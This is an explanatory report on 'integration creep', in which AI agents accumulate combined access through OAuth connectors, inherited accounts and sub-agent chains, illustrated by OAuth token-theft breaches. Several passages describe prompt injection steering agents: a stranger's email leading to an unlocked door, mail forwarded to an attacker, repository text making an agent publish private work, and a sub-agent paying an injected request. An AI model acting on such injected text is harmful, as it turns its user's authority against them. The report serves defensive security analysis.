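# Integration creep: how AI assistants come to hold more access than anyone decided to give them

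## What does it mean for an AI system to have a capability nobody granted?

Integration creep happens when an AI assistant gains access through many connections, each added for convenience, without anyone deciding how much access it should have overall. These assistants are agents, which are language models that choose actions and carry them out through tools, with some independence from their user. A language model alone only produces text. Someone has to link it to other services before it can run errands, and each link (called an integration or connector) lets it read from or act in one more service or device.

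A household might connect an assistant to its calendar in January to find free evenings. In March somebody adds email, because the details of most appointments are in the inbox. In May they add files, so the assistant can attach a lease to a message. In the autumn they buy a smart door lock and connect that too, to let the cleaner in on Thursdays. The assistant can now work out from the calendar when the house is empty, open the front door, and read text from anyone who knows the email address. If a plumber writes to propose "Tuesday at three", the assistant could mistake this for a confirmed visit and unlock the door while nobody is home. Someone in the household approved each of the four connections, but nobody decided that a stranger's message could lead to an open door.

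Products of this kind reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026. On 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month; previously, only the $100 plan included them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user opens to them. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) says that Meta's competing agent, Muse, "books, buys and negotiates" for its user. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). Both agents can reach emails, calendar events and logins, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). Logins matter most, since each one gives the agent access to another account.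 The CNA figure doesn't show how many services a typical user has connected.

### Older names for parts of the problem

"Integration creep" is not a settled term. TechTarget's *privilege creep* defines privilege creep as the gradual accumulation of access rights beyond what people need for their jobs. It usually happens when an employee changes roles, receives new rights and keeps the old ones. Permission creep means much the same, and Tenable's *Don’t Let Your Cloud Security Catch a Bad Case of Permission Creep* uses it for excessive and unused permissions in cloud accounts. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) apply the phrase to AI agents and warn that "individually reasonable additions can accumulate into over-entitlement".

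Both phrases mostly suggest unused rights, which an auditor can find and remove. The household's assistant uses the calendar, the mail, the files and the lock every week, so a search for unused permissions would find nothing. The problem is the combination of the four, which is the case for having a separate term.

The closest term in AI security is "excessive agency", which comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes the problem to excessive functionality (tools the job doesn't need), excessive permissions (more access to other systems than the job needs) and excessive autonomy (high-impact actions without a human's confirmation). In its example, a developer building an assistant to summarise incoming mail picks a plugin that can also send mail, and a malicious message leads the model to forward sensitive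 information to an attacker. OWASP suggests a fix for each cause: a plugin that can only read mail, read-only access to the mailbox, and a requirement that the user press "send".

A developer can ship an assistant with excessive agency on the first day, without any integration creep. Creep can also occur without failing OWASP's tests for functionality and permissions, because those tests compare each extension only with its own intended purpose. An assistant could pass both while its connections together give it a capability no one intended. Only the test for autonomy would be likely to catch the door case.

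Practitioners have become more worried about excessive agency. It rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents and contributions from hundreds of experts, so the rank reflects concern as well as recorded harm.

Integration creep requires no intention on the AI's part. People press the "connect" buttons for their own reasons, so a model with no goal beyond the current request ends up with as much access as a scheming one would. The resulting damage doesn't require a motive either. The plumber's visit, for example, went wrong because of a misreading. OWASP's definition of excessive agency applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and the causes OWASP lists include a badly worded prompt and a model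 that performs poorly.

### Permission and authority

A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one calendar. A grant is the decision to give an agent one or more permissions. Many grants happen through OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one application to act in another without handing over a password. The application requests a scope, a named bundle of permissions. If the request is approved, the application receives a token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use those permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Any permission beyond those is over-privilege.

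These words describe what an agent may do. Computer scientists use a separate word, authority, for what it can bring about. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro define permissions as the actions a program may perform on objects it can reach directly, and authority as the effects it can cause, either directly or through other programs it may interact with. In their example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob does not, but Alice may talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission, because Alice acts as his proxy.

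Alan Karp gave a shorter version on a mailing list in August 2026 (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026). A user may have permission only to call a service, but if that call causes the service to change a database, changing the database is within the user's authority.

An agent's permissions therefore don't fully determine its authority. Bob's authority depends on both who may talk to whom and how Alice behaves. Miller and Shapiro point out that an analyst can still compute a bound from the permissions alone, by following every permitted path and assuming the worst of every program along it. For any given effect, the result is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". To rule out more effects, the analyst has to know how particular programs behave. This is hard for a language model because its behaviour varies with the text it reads, so a cautious analyst is left with many maybes.

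The distinction belongs to work on object capabilities, in which a program can use only those objects to which it holds a reference, and the reference itself carries the permission. Miller (2006) set out the approach at length in *Robust Composition*, starting from the problem that separately written programs may interfere with one another in ways nobody anticipated once someone combines them so that they can cooperate. That comes close to describing the household's assistant. Miller defined permission and authority informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it could do eventually.

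Miller and Shapiro blame the amount of authority programs hold on the way ordinary operating systems grant it. A game of Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, but it can do everything its user can, including read the user's email. The system is designed to work this way. They compare two Unix commands that produce the same copy of a file. The command "cp" receives two file names as plain text, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With "cat", the user's command shell can open the two files first and pass on only those, so the program needs no other access. An assistant that receives a task in words, along with a credential for a whole account, is in the same position as "cp".

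Miller and Shapiro also remark that the principle of least privilege could mean either least permission or least authority, which they consider enormously different. The difference matters in practice for an agent with many connections, because an administrator can trim every permission to what the agent's task needs and still leave it able to cause far more than anyone wanted.

Parkinson and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents under the name effective authority. They define it as which operations an agent can cause a deployment to perform on which resources at a given time, either directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. They acknowledge that this is hard to measure, because the component that issues credentials can count only the authority it has issued, while tools may hold their own credentials and tool servers may keep old tokens.

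Someone can also gain the use of authority they were never granted through a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that they lead into using it for them. In the textbook case, a compiler is allowed to write to a protected system area for its own housekeeping. A user without that right names a file in that area as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrites it. With agents, the usual way to confuse the deputy is prompt injection, which is text in an email, document or web page that the model treats as an instruction. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, classify prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. They observe that an inbox is both something an agent has permission to read and a source of text written by strangers. Checking identity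 does not help, because confirming that a request came from the user's own agent does not establish whether the user wanted it.

### Bundled, inherited and combined

"Nobody granted it" can mean different things, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes a person grants a capability as part of a broader permission. Someone who wants ChatGPT to find a document connects a Dropbox account. According to Dropbox, the connection may then allow viewing, creating, moving and deleting files and folders, and editing shared links, depending on the features in use. The person has formally granted the power to delete while thinking about search. The remedy is to bundle fewer permissions together. The contents of a bundle can also change after the first approval. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced new actions for existing apps, including the ability to write, and told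 administrators to review the scopes and re-authorise where needed.

Sometimes an assistant inherits its permissions from a user's account. According to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*, the app lets ChatGPT search SharePoint content that the user's Microsoft account can already access. SharePoint is Microsoft's system for sharing documents within an organisation, and a long-serving employee's account may still open folders from departments they have left. Someone granted that access to the employee, perhaps years earlier, without an assistant in mind. A narrower connector helps only partly, because the account itself has more access than it needs.

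The hardest case is an ability that arises only from a combination of permissions. ClickUp, a maker of project-management software, lets customers build shared agents and connect personal apps to them. ClickUp's *Use Brain AI tools from personal connections* warns that this exposes data from the connected app to anyone who can interact with the agent. Suppose the app is a mailbox. Its owner allowed the agent to read the mail, and the workspace allowed colleagues to talk to the agent. No one allowed the colleagues to read the mail, yet they can now learn what is in it. The agent is in Alice's position in the earlier Alice and Bob example. Each permission may be no broader than its purpose requires, in which case there is no excess access to remove.

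Administrators' controls mostly work one connection at a time. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes separate controls for which members can use an app, which outside account it connects to, which actions are available and when ChatGPT must ask first. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, many apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, although users generally still have to sign in to their own accounts. An OpenAI checklist for school districts has administrators review, before they enable an app, what it can do, whether it is read-only and whether the source system holds sensitive information. One item, on whether an agent can use the app, bears on how apps combine, but no item has the administrator consider the new app together with those already running. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation, list limits on aggregate authority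 among the main unresolved gaps.

### One GitHub token in numbers

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. GitHub is a service where programmers keep code in repositories and discuss faults and requests as "issues". The assistant can connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. If the user signs in with a classic personal access token, an older type of credential, with the "repo" scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. Summarising the issues takes two read-only tools.

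The size of the surplus depends on the number of repositories. Elsewhere, the paper describes a hypothetical user with 50: one public repository the user owns, another public one the user contributes to, and 48 private ones. Counting each tool in each repository as one operation–resource pair gives the following.

| What the agent holds | Tools × repositories | Pairs | Pairs that can write |
|---|---|---|---|
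| Classic token with "repo" scope | 40 × 50 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Same, without the tools that write | 24 × 50 | 1,200 | 0 |
| All tools, in one repository only | 40 × 1 | 40 | 16 |
| What the summary needs | 2 × 1 | 2 | 0 |

The multiplication is crude because some tools will not apply to every repository, and a pair that reads a list of issues is less serious than one that overwrites code (Parkinson and colleagues weight a write at three times a read in their proposed authority budget). Still, the table shows that limiting the agent to one repository removes far more of the excess than making it read-only. Read-only access, probably the first precaution most people would think of, leaves 1,200 pairs and lets the agent read the contents of all 48 private repositories. Confining it to one repository leaves 40 pairs. In a reported attack on this kind of connection, text in a public repository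 steered an agent into publishing its user's private work.

GitHub also offers a fine-grained token, which the user could have limited to reading that one repository. Parkinson and colleagues judge that this would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires the agent to write code, and the task after that may involve a different repository. Each time, the user must issue a new token or widen the old one, whereas the classic token covers every case.

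## How do OAuth connections come to allow more than users intended?

The GitHub user in the last example created a token by hand and could see its settings. Most people who connect an assistant never handle a token. They press a button, sign in and take a few seconds to approve a request. The two services then exchange credentials in the background, and the resulting access can last for years.

An application presents an access token to use a service. Many applications also hold a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) distinguishes both tokens from the user's grant, or authorisation. It is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth.

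### From request to revocation

Suppose an employee wants an assistant to prepare notes before meetings. The assistant has to read the calendar and find related messages in the work mailbox.

The assistant's developer first decides which scopes to request, but can choose only from those the email provider offers. If the provider has a scope for reading the whole mailbox and none for reading only messages from the people in tomorrow's meeting, the developer has to request the whole mailbox. GitHub's "repo" scope is coarse in this way, and so were many of the tokens held by IFTTT, a service that links apps and household devices. Developers can also bundle in permissions the assistant doesn't need yet. If it may one day send replies, requesting permission to send at the start is easier than interrupting users with a new request later.

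The employee then signs in with the provider and sees a consent screen that shows the assistant's name and the permissions it requests. Some providers let users refuse individual permissions, while others require them to accept or refuse all of them together. In both cases, the employee approves a type of access rather than a particular task. Permission to "read your email" covers the notes for Tuesday's meeting, but also a search through ten years of correspondence.

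People who click "Allow" may also be mistaken about who is requesting access. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that began in mid-2025 against companies that keep customer records in Salesforce. Callers posing as IT support talked employees through approving an application that looked like Data Loader, a legitimate Salesforce tool. The application belonged to the callers, who could then query the company's records with the employees' privileges.

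After the approval, the provider issues an access token, which often lasts about an hour. The token covers everything in the approved scopes, so the assistant can open any message in the mailbox, whether or not a meeting is coming up. Anyone who copies the token can usually do the same until it expires.

An hour is too short for an assistant that works every day, so the provider usually issues a refresh token as well. Watson points out that a refresh token only lets the application obtain new access tokens while the authorisation lasts, and does not renew the authorisation itself. But many authorisations have no end date. The OAuth 2.0 standard has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting".

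The product can change during that time. Developers normally have to ask the user again for a new scope, but they may not have to ask before putting the old scopes to a new use. A year later, the employee who let the assistant read mail for meeting notes might find it drafting performance reviews from the same mail. The product's owner can change too. Salesloft, which makes sales software, bought the AI chatbot company Drift in 2024, according to SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident*. A sale like this can give the new owner control of tokens that customers granted to the old one.

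Some providers set limits that the standard does not require. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists reasons from Google's documentation why a refresh token may stop working, including six months of inactivity, revocation by the user and, if the token covers Gmail, a change of password. The inactivity limit removes access that the application has stopped using. It does not affect an assistant that still checks the inbox every hour for a user who has forgotten it, because the assistant keeps using its token.

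Watson's draft would have providers tell the application how long the authorisation has left and how long the application may hold a refresh token without exchanging it. In Watson's example, a user allows access for ten days and the provider requires an exchange at least every seven. Each token then lasts seven days or until the authorisation ends, whichever comes first. A token issued on day 2 lasts the full seven days, but one issued on day 7 lasts only three because the authorisation ends on day 10. If the application leaves its first token unused until day 8, the exchange fails even though the authorisation has two days left.

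An application could use this information to warn its user before access ended. Watson suggests that the risk of interrupting service may have discouraged providers from offering time limits, and that users would notice interruptions most in background applications that rely on a calendar or inbox. Many assistants fit that description. But the draft does not require an end date, so providers may leave it out or enter an arbitrarily long period, such as ten years.

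If the authorisation never expires, the user or an administrator has to revoke it in the provider's settings. Deleting the assistant from a phone or letting a subscription lapse may leave the authorisation in place. Microsoft observes that organisations often create applications for temporary use and rarely remove them afterwards, so the permissions remain.

A departing employee can leave grants behind in the same way. Disabling the account generally cuts off the applications that depend on it, but the company may keep the account open to catch stray mail or because a shared process runs under it. The old approvals then stay in force, and perhaps nobody at the company knows about them.

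### The "Allow All" grant at Vercel

In four sets of thefts in 2025 and 2026, people stole tokens for such connections and used them. The thefts show how much authority the integrations held, but not what a model would do with it, because no AI agent acted on its own.

The case closest to AI assistants began with Context AI, a small company that released an "AI Office Suite" in June 2025. Its agents helped users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in users' other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and software for developers, signed up with a work account. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee do this. Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but by trying a consumer product, the employee gave an outside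 company access to a corporate account.

In March 2026 Context AI found an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the product down. In April, using information from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. One of those tokens appears to have given access to Vercel's Google Workspace, which includes email, calendars and documents. Shutting down Context AI's servers would not by itself have cancelled a copied token, and someone also had to revoke the authorisation at Google.

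Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs.

Vercel calls the exposed variables "non-sensitive" only because customers had not marked them as sensitive. It told customers to treat any keys, tokens and database credentials among them as potentially exposed and to replace them. It also warned that deleting a Vercel account would not be enough, since a stolen credential might still give access to another system.

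The exposure affected what Vercel calls a limited subset of customers, plus a small number of accounts it identified later. Vercel also found signs of compromise in a few other accounts, apparently unrelated to this incident. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes, which many developers build into their own programs. Context AI reported that its current business product, which runs in customers' own systems, was unaffected. But Vercel warned that the compromise of Context AI's application potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

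Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. Its repairs included stronger defaults for environment variables and a security overview for whole teams. These protect stored secrets, the last link in the chain. To address the first link, Vercel advised Workspace administrators everywhere to check whether anyone in their organisation had used the Context AI application.

The detail about "Allow All" comes from Context AI, which had an interest in pointing to its user's choices and Vercel's settings. Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention it and traces the incident to the compromise of Context AI. The two accounts are compatible, but neither explains how one token led to control of the whole Workspace account. A narrower grant might have stopped the attacker at the start, but the published facts don't establish this.

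Vercel also judged the attacker to be highly sophisticated, and each further step took skill. The token's effective authority included the customers' credentials only under the kind of worst-case analysis that Miller and Shapiro describe, and few people approving an office assistant would do that analysis.

### Salesloft Drift and the secrets in support tickets

Drift was also an AI tool, which CyberScoop describes as a chat agent for sales and leads. Customers connected it to their Salesforce databases and sometimes to their email. The thefts had little to do with its AI. According to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and then took customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud systems. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings, nobody yet knew how the intruders had got into the GitHub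 account.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report for Google, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce databases. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace.

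Larsen and colleagues judge that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which can end up in a customer database when people paste them into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 tokens for its own services. It saw no suspicious activity involving the tokens and replaced them all. Permission to read customer records could therefore have led to access to other systems that Drift's grant did not mention.

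The email connection gave narrower access than the Salesforce one. On 9 August a thief used Drift's tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the thief could reach only mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same company. In Salesforce, the same stolen store of tokens gave access to bulk company records. The access depended on what each customer had connected and how.

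Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that the breach involved "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that it affected them, according to The Hacker News. The number that actually lost data could lie anywhere between those figures.

One victim, SpyCloud, which sells protection against identity theft, was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift. It no longer had a business reason for the connection, but its token still linked Drift to its Salesforce records, and it cut the connection only after learning of the incident. SpyCloud believes the intruder reached standard customer-relationship fields, and it told its own customers that data about their dealings with the company had been exposed.

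### Gainsight's eight-year-old tokens

An incident in November 2025 made it clearer how long a token can keep working after it is no longer needed. Salesforce noticed unusual requests made with tokens belonging to Gainsight, which makes customer management software that many of its customers connect to Salesforce. Someone claiming to be behind the activity then emailed a file of 285 Gainsight tokens to Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm investigating the case.

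Customers had issued the oldest of these tokens in October 2017 and the newest in August 2023, according to Prem Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer. On 22 October 2025 the thieves tested about 250 tokens to see which still worked, and between 16 and 19 November they used the working ones to query customers' Salesforce data. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says the unauthorised access lasted longer, from 23 October to 19 November.

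Customers had replaced most of the 285 tokens over the years as they routinely updated their credentials. By late November about 23% of them, or roughly 65, still existed in Gainsight's systems, and those were enough for an attack. The number Salesforce would still have accepted may have been different, but the figure suggests that routine updates had removed around three-quarters of the exposure.

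Nobody found out where the tokens were stolen from. Parameswaran reports that Gainsight's logs went back one year, while the tokens were probably stolen around August 2023. They may have leaked from Gainsight or from somewhere outside its control, and the company decided to act as though it was at fault. According to Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary*, Mandiant found no evidence of an active intruder in the available logs. That finding offers limited reassurance because the logs did not cover the period when the theft probably happened. A token that lasts eight years can easily remain valid after the records an investigator would need are gone.

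Parameswaran blames the attack on long-lived tokens, which stayed valid until someone revoked or replaced them. He says such tokens are common across the industry because frequent expiry breaks integrations and logs users out. Gainsight later began replacing tokens every few hours, made each refresh token single-use, and restricted the network addresses from which tokens could be used. He expects these measures to block the same attack or materially limit it. The original access therefore seems to have lasted far longer than the product needed, since the integration could run with short-lived tokens.

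The number of victims is even less certain than in the Drift breach. According to FINRA, the attackers claimed hundreds of victims, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers were looking into more than 200 cases. Salesforce at first identified three affected customers, and Gainsight knew of "only a handful" whose data the attackers had accessed. CyberScoop attributes part of the confusion to the two companies publishing separate updates, each about its own systems. A customer whose token was in the file had not necessarily lost any data.

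### Klue's abandoned prototype

Klue, a company that collects information about its customers' competitors, suffered a break-in in June 2026 that led to thefts. Huntress, a security company that was among the victims, traced the break-in to a "long-disused but still active credential". The Hacker News (2026) reports that Klue had created the credential to try out an integration with another company's product, then abandoned the integration.

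Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) identifies the credential as a GitHub personal access token, the type used in the earlier numerical example. On 11 June an intruder used it to add code to the service that managed Klue's integrations, and collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue disabled the compromised credential and replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. CrowdStrike could not determine how the intruder had obtained the GitHub token.

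Klue had kept a credential it no longer used, and that credential gave access to a store of others that customers were still using. According to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), customers had connected Klue's product to services including Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Google Drive and Slack. Each customer had decided only about its own connections, but Klue's integration service held them all, so a single break-in could affect many customers at once.

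About two dozen companies confirmed that thieves had entered their Salesforce databases, and the alleged total is 195 affected customers, according to SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked*. The confirmed victims included the password manager LastPass and several security companies, so security expertise did not reliably lead firms to notice what an integration could reach.

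Obsidian Security, which sells monitoring for such connections, examined data from several affected organisations in its *Technical Analysis of the Klue Attack* (2026). Thieves took about 13.9 million records from one organisation. At another, they queried more than 100 kinds of record, including support cases, file attachments, contracts and quotes. Klue tells sales staff about competitors, so it presumably has little use for most of these. Of the four cases, this is the clearest sign of an integration with broader permissions than its job required, although Obsidian does not compare the permissions with what each customer used Klue for.

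Narrower permissions would not have fully solved the problem. At a third organisation, the thieves queried only ten kinds of record, all basic ones such as contacts, accounts and sales opportunities, but took more data by volume there than from any other organisation Obsidian examined. An integration may need to read contacts without needing to export every contact the company has, but an ordinary scope for reading contacts allows both.

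Klue responded by banning personal access tokens across its GitHub organisation and moving its processes to alternatives that include short-lived credentials. It also expanded its monitoring, though misuse of stolen tokens can be hard to detect. Microsoft found that activity in the Salesforce thefts often looked like an integration's normal work, because the thieves used approved applications and set off no unusual sign-ins. Obsidian Security is more optimistic, because Klue's integration had behaved so consistently before June that the theft stood out against its past activity. That comparison works best for software that does the same job every day. A general-purpose assistant might search contracts on Monday and export contacts on Tuesday because its user asked it to, so an administrator would have a harder time recognising a thief.

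## What does an agent inherit from the account it runs under?

An agent makes every request to another service under some account, and it has that account's permissions. The choice of account therefore determines much of what the agent can reach before anyone gives it a task. In the Klue thefts, the account belonged to the integration, whereas an office assistant often uses the employee's own account.

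### Three accounts for one invoice agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to help Maya, who works in finance, by finding overdue invoices and drafting reminders. Maya moved there from human resources three years ago and can still open her old team's folders. The company could let the agent act as Maya. It could run the agent under a service account (an account for software rather than a person) that a payroll program already uses. Or it could create an identity for this agent alone.

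| The agent runs under | Reach on the first day | What widens it later | Name in the audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's account | Invoices, Maya's other files and the old HR folders | Someone shares a file with Maya or with the whole company | Maya |
| The shared service account | Invoices and payroll records | An administrator extends the account for any program that uses it | The service account |
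| Its own identity | Whatever an administrator assigns | An administrator changes the agent's permissions, or those of a group it belongs to | The agent |

If the agent acts as Maya through OAuth, its scopes still limit what it can do, but a scope for reading files covers the HR folders as well as the invoices. If the finance director adds Maya to a folder about planned redundancies, the agent may be able to read it the same afternoon, even though the director was probably thinking only of her.

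With the shared service account, the agent can gain access when an administrator changes the account for another program, even one the agent's users have never heard of. If payroll later needs to change employees' bank details, an administrator who gives the account that permission also gives it to the invoice agent. Such accounts may also have too much access from the start. According to RK's *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (2026), developers often use them because they are the fastest way to get a demo working, and the same permissions then carry over into production.

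A new identity starts with no permissions, so somebody has to choose them. OpenAI advertises agent identities as a way to "scope access to exactly what each task requires". An administrator can use them that way, but one in a hurry can still give an agent access to the whole finance drive.

An agent with a separate identity can also have more access than the person using it. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that teams can build and use together in ChatGPT or Slack, within permissions their organisation sets. If a shared agent can read every invoice and a trainee can read only a few, the agent has to check the trainee's permissions before it answers. Otherwise the trainee can use the agent's access, much as colleagues could in the ClickUp example.

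The choice of account also affects what an investigator can learn from the logs after an invoice disappears. If the agent runs under Maya's account, the log may not show whether she or the agent deleted the invoice. If the agent shares a service account with the payroll program, the log doesn't show which of the two programs did it. If the agent has its own account, the log shows that the agent did it, but the investigator still needs a record of who asked it to.

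### How companies say they do it

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 52% said their organisations' agents used an application or workload identity, which belongs to a piece of software and may not be specific to one agent. It also reports that 43% said agents used shared or generic service accounts, 36% said agents had dedicated identities, 31% said agents operated under a human user's identity, and 12% were unsure.

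These figures add up to 174% because respondents could choose several answers. They are shares of the organisations that use each arrangement at all, not of the agents that run under it. The gap between 43% and 36% could be due to chance in a sample this small.

Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. Aembit has a commercial interest in a finding that companies manage agents' identities badly. The results are also based on professionals' impressions, and nobody inspected the accounts.

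Respondents also reported how an agent's access is typically determined. Only 18% said it depends on the agent's own permissions, half the share that reported dedicated identities. About 23% said it follows the permissions of the person making the request, 25% named predefined rules or automation logic, and 11% named a shared account. The questions about identities and access aren't directly comparable, because the first covered any use and the second covered the typical case. Still, the gap suggests that some companies give an agent its own identity but don't usually base its access on its own permissions.

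Of the respondents, 52% said agents sometimes or often inherit access meant for a human or another system, 29% said this rarely or never happens, and 19% didn't know.

### Why unused access starts to matter

Maya hasn't opened the HR folders in three years. To misuse them, she would have to remember they exist, work out which file she wanted and look for it. Most people never do, so a company can leave thousands of permissions too broad for years without noticing any harm.

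Suppose Maya can open 50,000 files and opened 500 of them last year. Mistaken permissions on the other 49,500 made no practical difference, but they matter once an assistant searches all 50,000 for every question. Maya might ask who will be away from the finance team in the spring and get an answer drawn from a confidential draft about redundancies, even if she doesn't know the file's name or want to see it.

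Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents and messages, ran into this problem soon after installing it. A November 2024 account on Slashdot describes IT departments that had set permissions loosely, for example by selecting "allow all" for HR software instead of picking individual users. This caused little trouble until Copilot gave ordinary employees a way to find the material. Some customers then found that Copilot could let employees read an executive's inbox or sensitive HR documents. A Microsoft employee familiar with the complaints said, "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails." The employee was anonymous and didn't say how many customers were affected, so the account is better evidence of how this happens than of how often it does.

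Microsoft responded by advising administrators to test Copilot on lower-risk SharePoint sites, remove sensitive content from its reach and restrict pages to particular teams, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft releases guidance to stop Copilot AI from oversharing sensitive data*. In its slides on securing Copilot, Microsoft lists access to information "beyond what the user needs for their role" as a risk and offers tools for finding files that companies have shared too widely.

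Microsoft says Copilot follows the permissions a user already has. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* agrees, and blames years of neglected data management that Copilot made impossible to ignore. This is correct about the permissions, but before Copilot arrived, hardly anyone could have found the files they exposed. An administrator who chose "allow all" to save time accepted a small risk, and the company increased it by installing the assistant. Petri advises companies to block Copilot from the obvious high-risk areas first and look for subtler oversharing afterwards, because nobody can correct every permission in an old system by hand.

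Blocking an assistant from material its user can open requires a separate control, which can fail. Companies label some emails confidential and set policies to keep automated systems from reading them. Fox News reports that from 21 January 2026, a bug led Copilot to read and summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these policies. Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren’t already authorized to see". In a fuller statement, quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected content and said it had deployed a fix worldwide.

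The users had written the affected emails themselves, so this failure was much milder than an employee reading the chief executive's inbox. But the labels were meant to give the assistant less access than its user, and for a time they failed to do that.

Assistants from other companies also inherit the user's access to files. According to Microsoft, some of their connectors fetch a file only when someone asks a question, while others copy files into the outside company's index to make searches faster. Microsoft sells a competing product and has a reason to stress that data leaves its systems, but the difference matters when access is revoked. If Maya loses access to the HR folders, a connector that checks with Microsoft at each request should stop returning those files at once, but one that searches a copy may keep returning them until somebody updates or deletes the copy.

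### From the user to the tool

So far Maya's agent has worked alone, but many products have a main agent that divides a task among sub-agents, each with its own tools. Surapani and colleagues describe the resulting chain of authority in five layers. The first is the human user, who is the source of legitimate authority. The second is the operator, the organisation that sets up the agent, chooses its tools and supplies its credentials. The third is the main agent, which plans the work and assigns parts of it to the fourth layer, the sub-agents. These call the fifth layer, the tools, such as databases and mail systems, that carry out the actions. The layers describe who passes authority to whom, and in real systems the chain may branch and merge.

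In a well-designed chain, each handover passes on the same authority or less. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authority drift" for cases where the permission used at the end is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than what the user granted.

Suppose Maya asks the main agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox, which requires only read access. The main agent passes part of the task to a finance sub-agent, along with a short written instruction and a credential that can also make payments. It reuses this credential because that is easier than creating a narrower one. Maya's request implied that the sub-agent should only read, but nothing in the credential enforces that limit.

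Surapani and colleagues describe how this could go wrong if one of the messages contains a stranger's request for a payment. The main agent passes the request to the sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the payment service pays because the credential it receives is valid. This is another case of the confused deputy, with the mistake spread over several programs. Even without an attack, a sub-agent could make the payment if it misread a vague instruction such as "deal with the March invoices".

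Keeping the credentials apart doesn't fully solve this. RK describes one agent that summarises an untrusted document and passes the summary to a second agent, which can change a live system. The first agent has no write permission and gives the second no credential, but the document's author may still influence what the second agent writes, because that agent acts on the summary. RK presents this as a common design weakness but doesn't report an actual incident.

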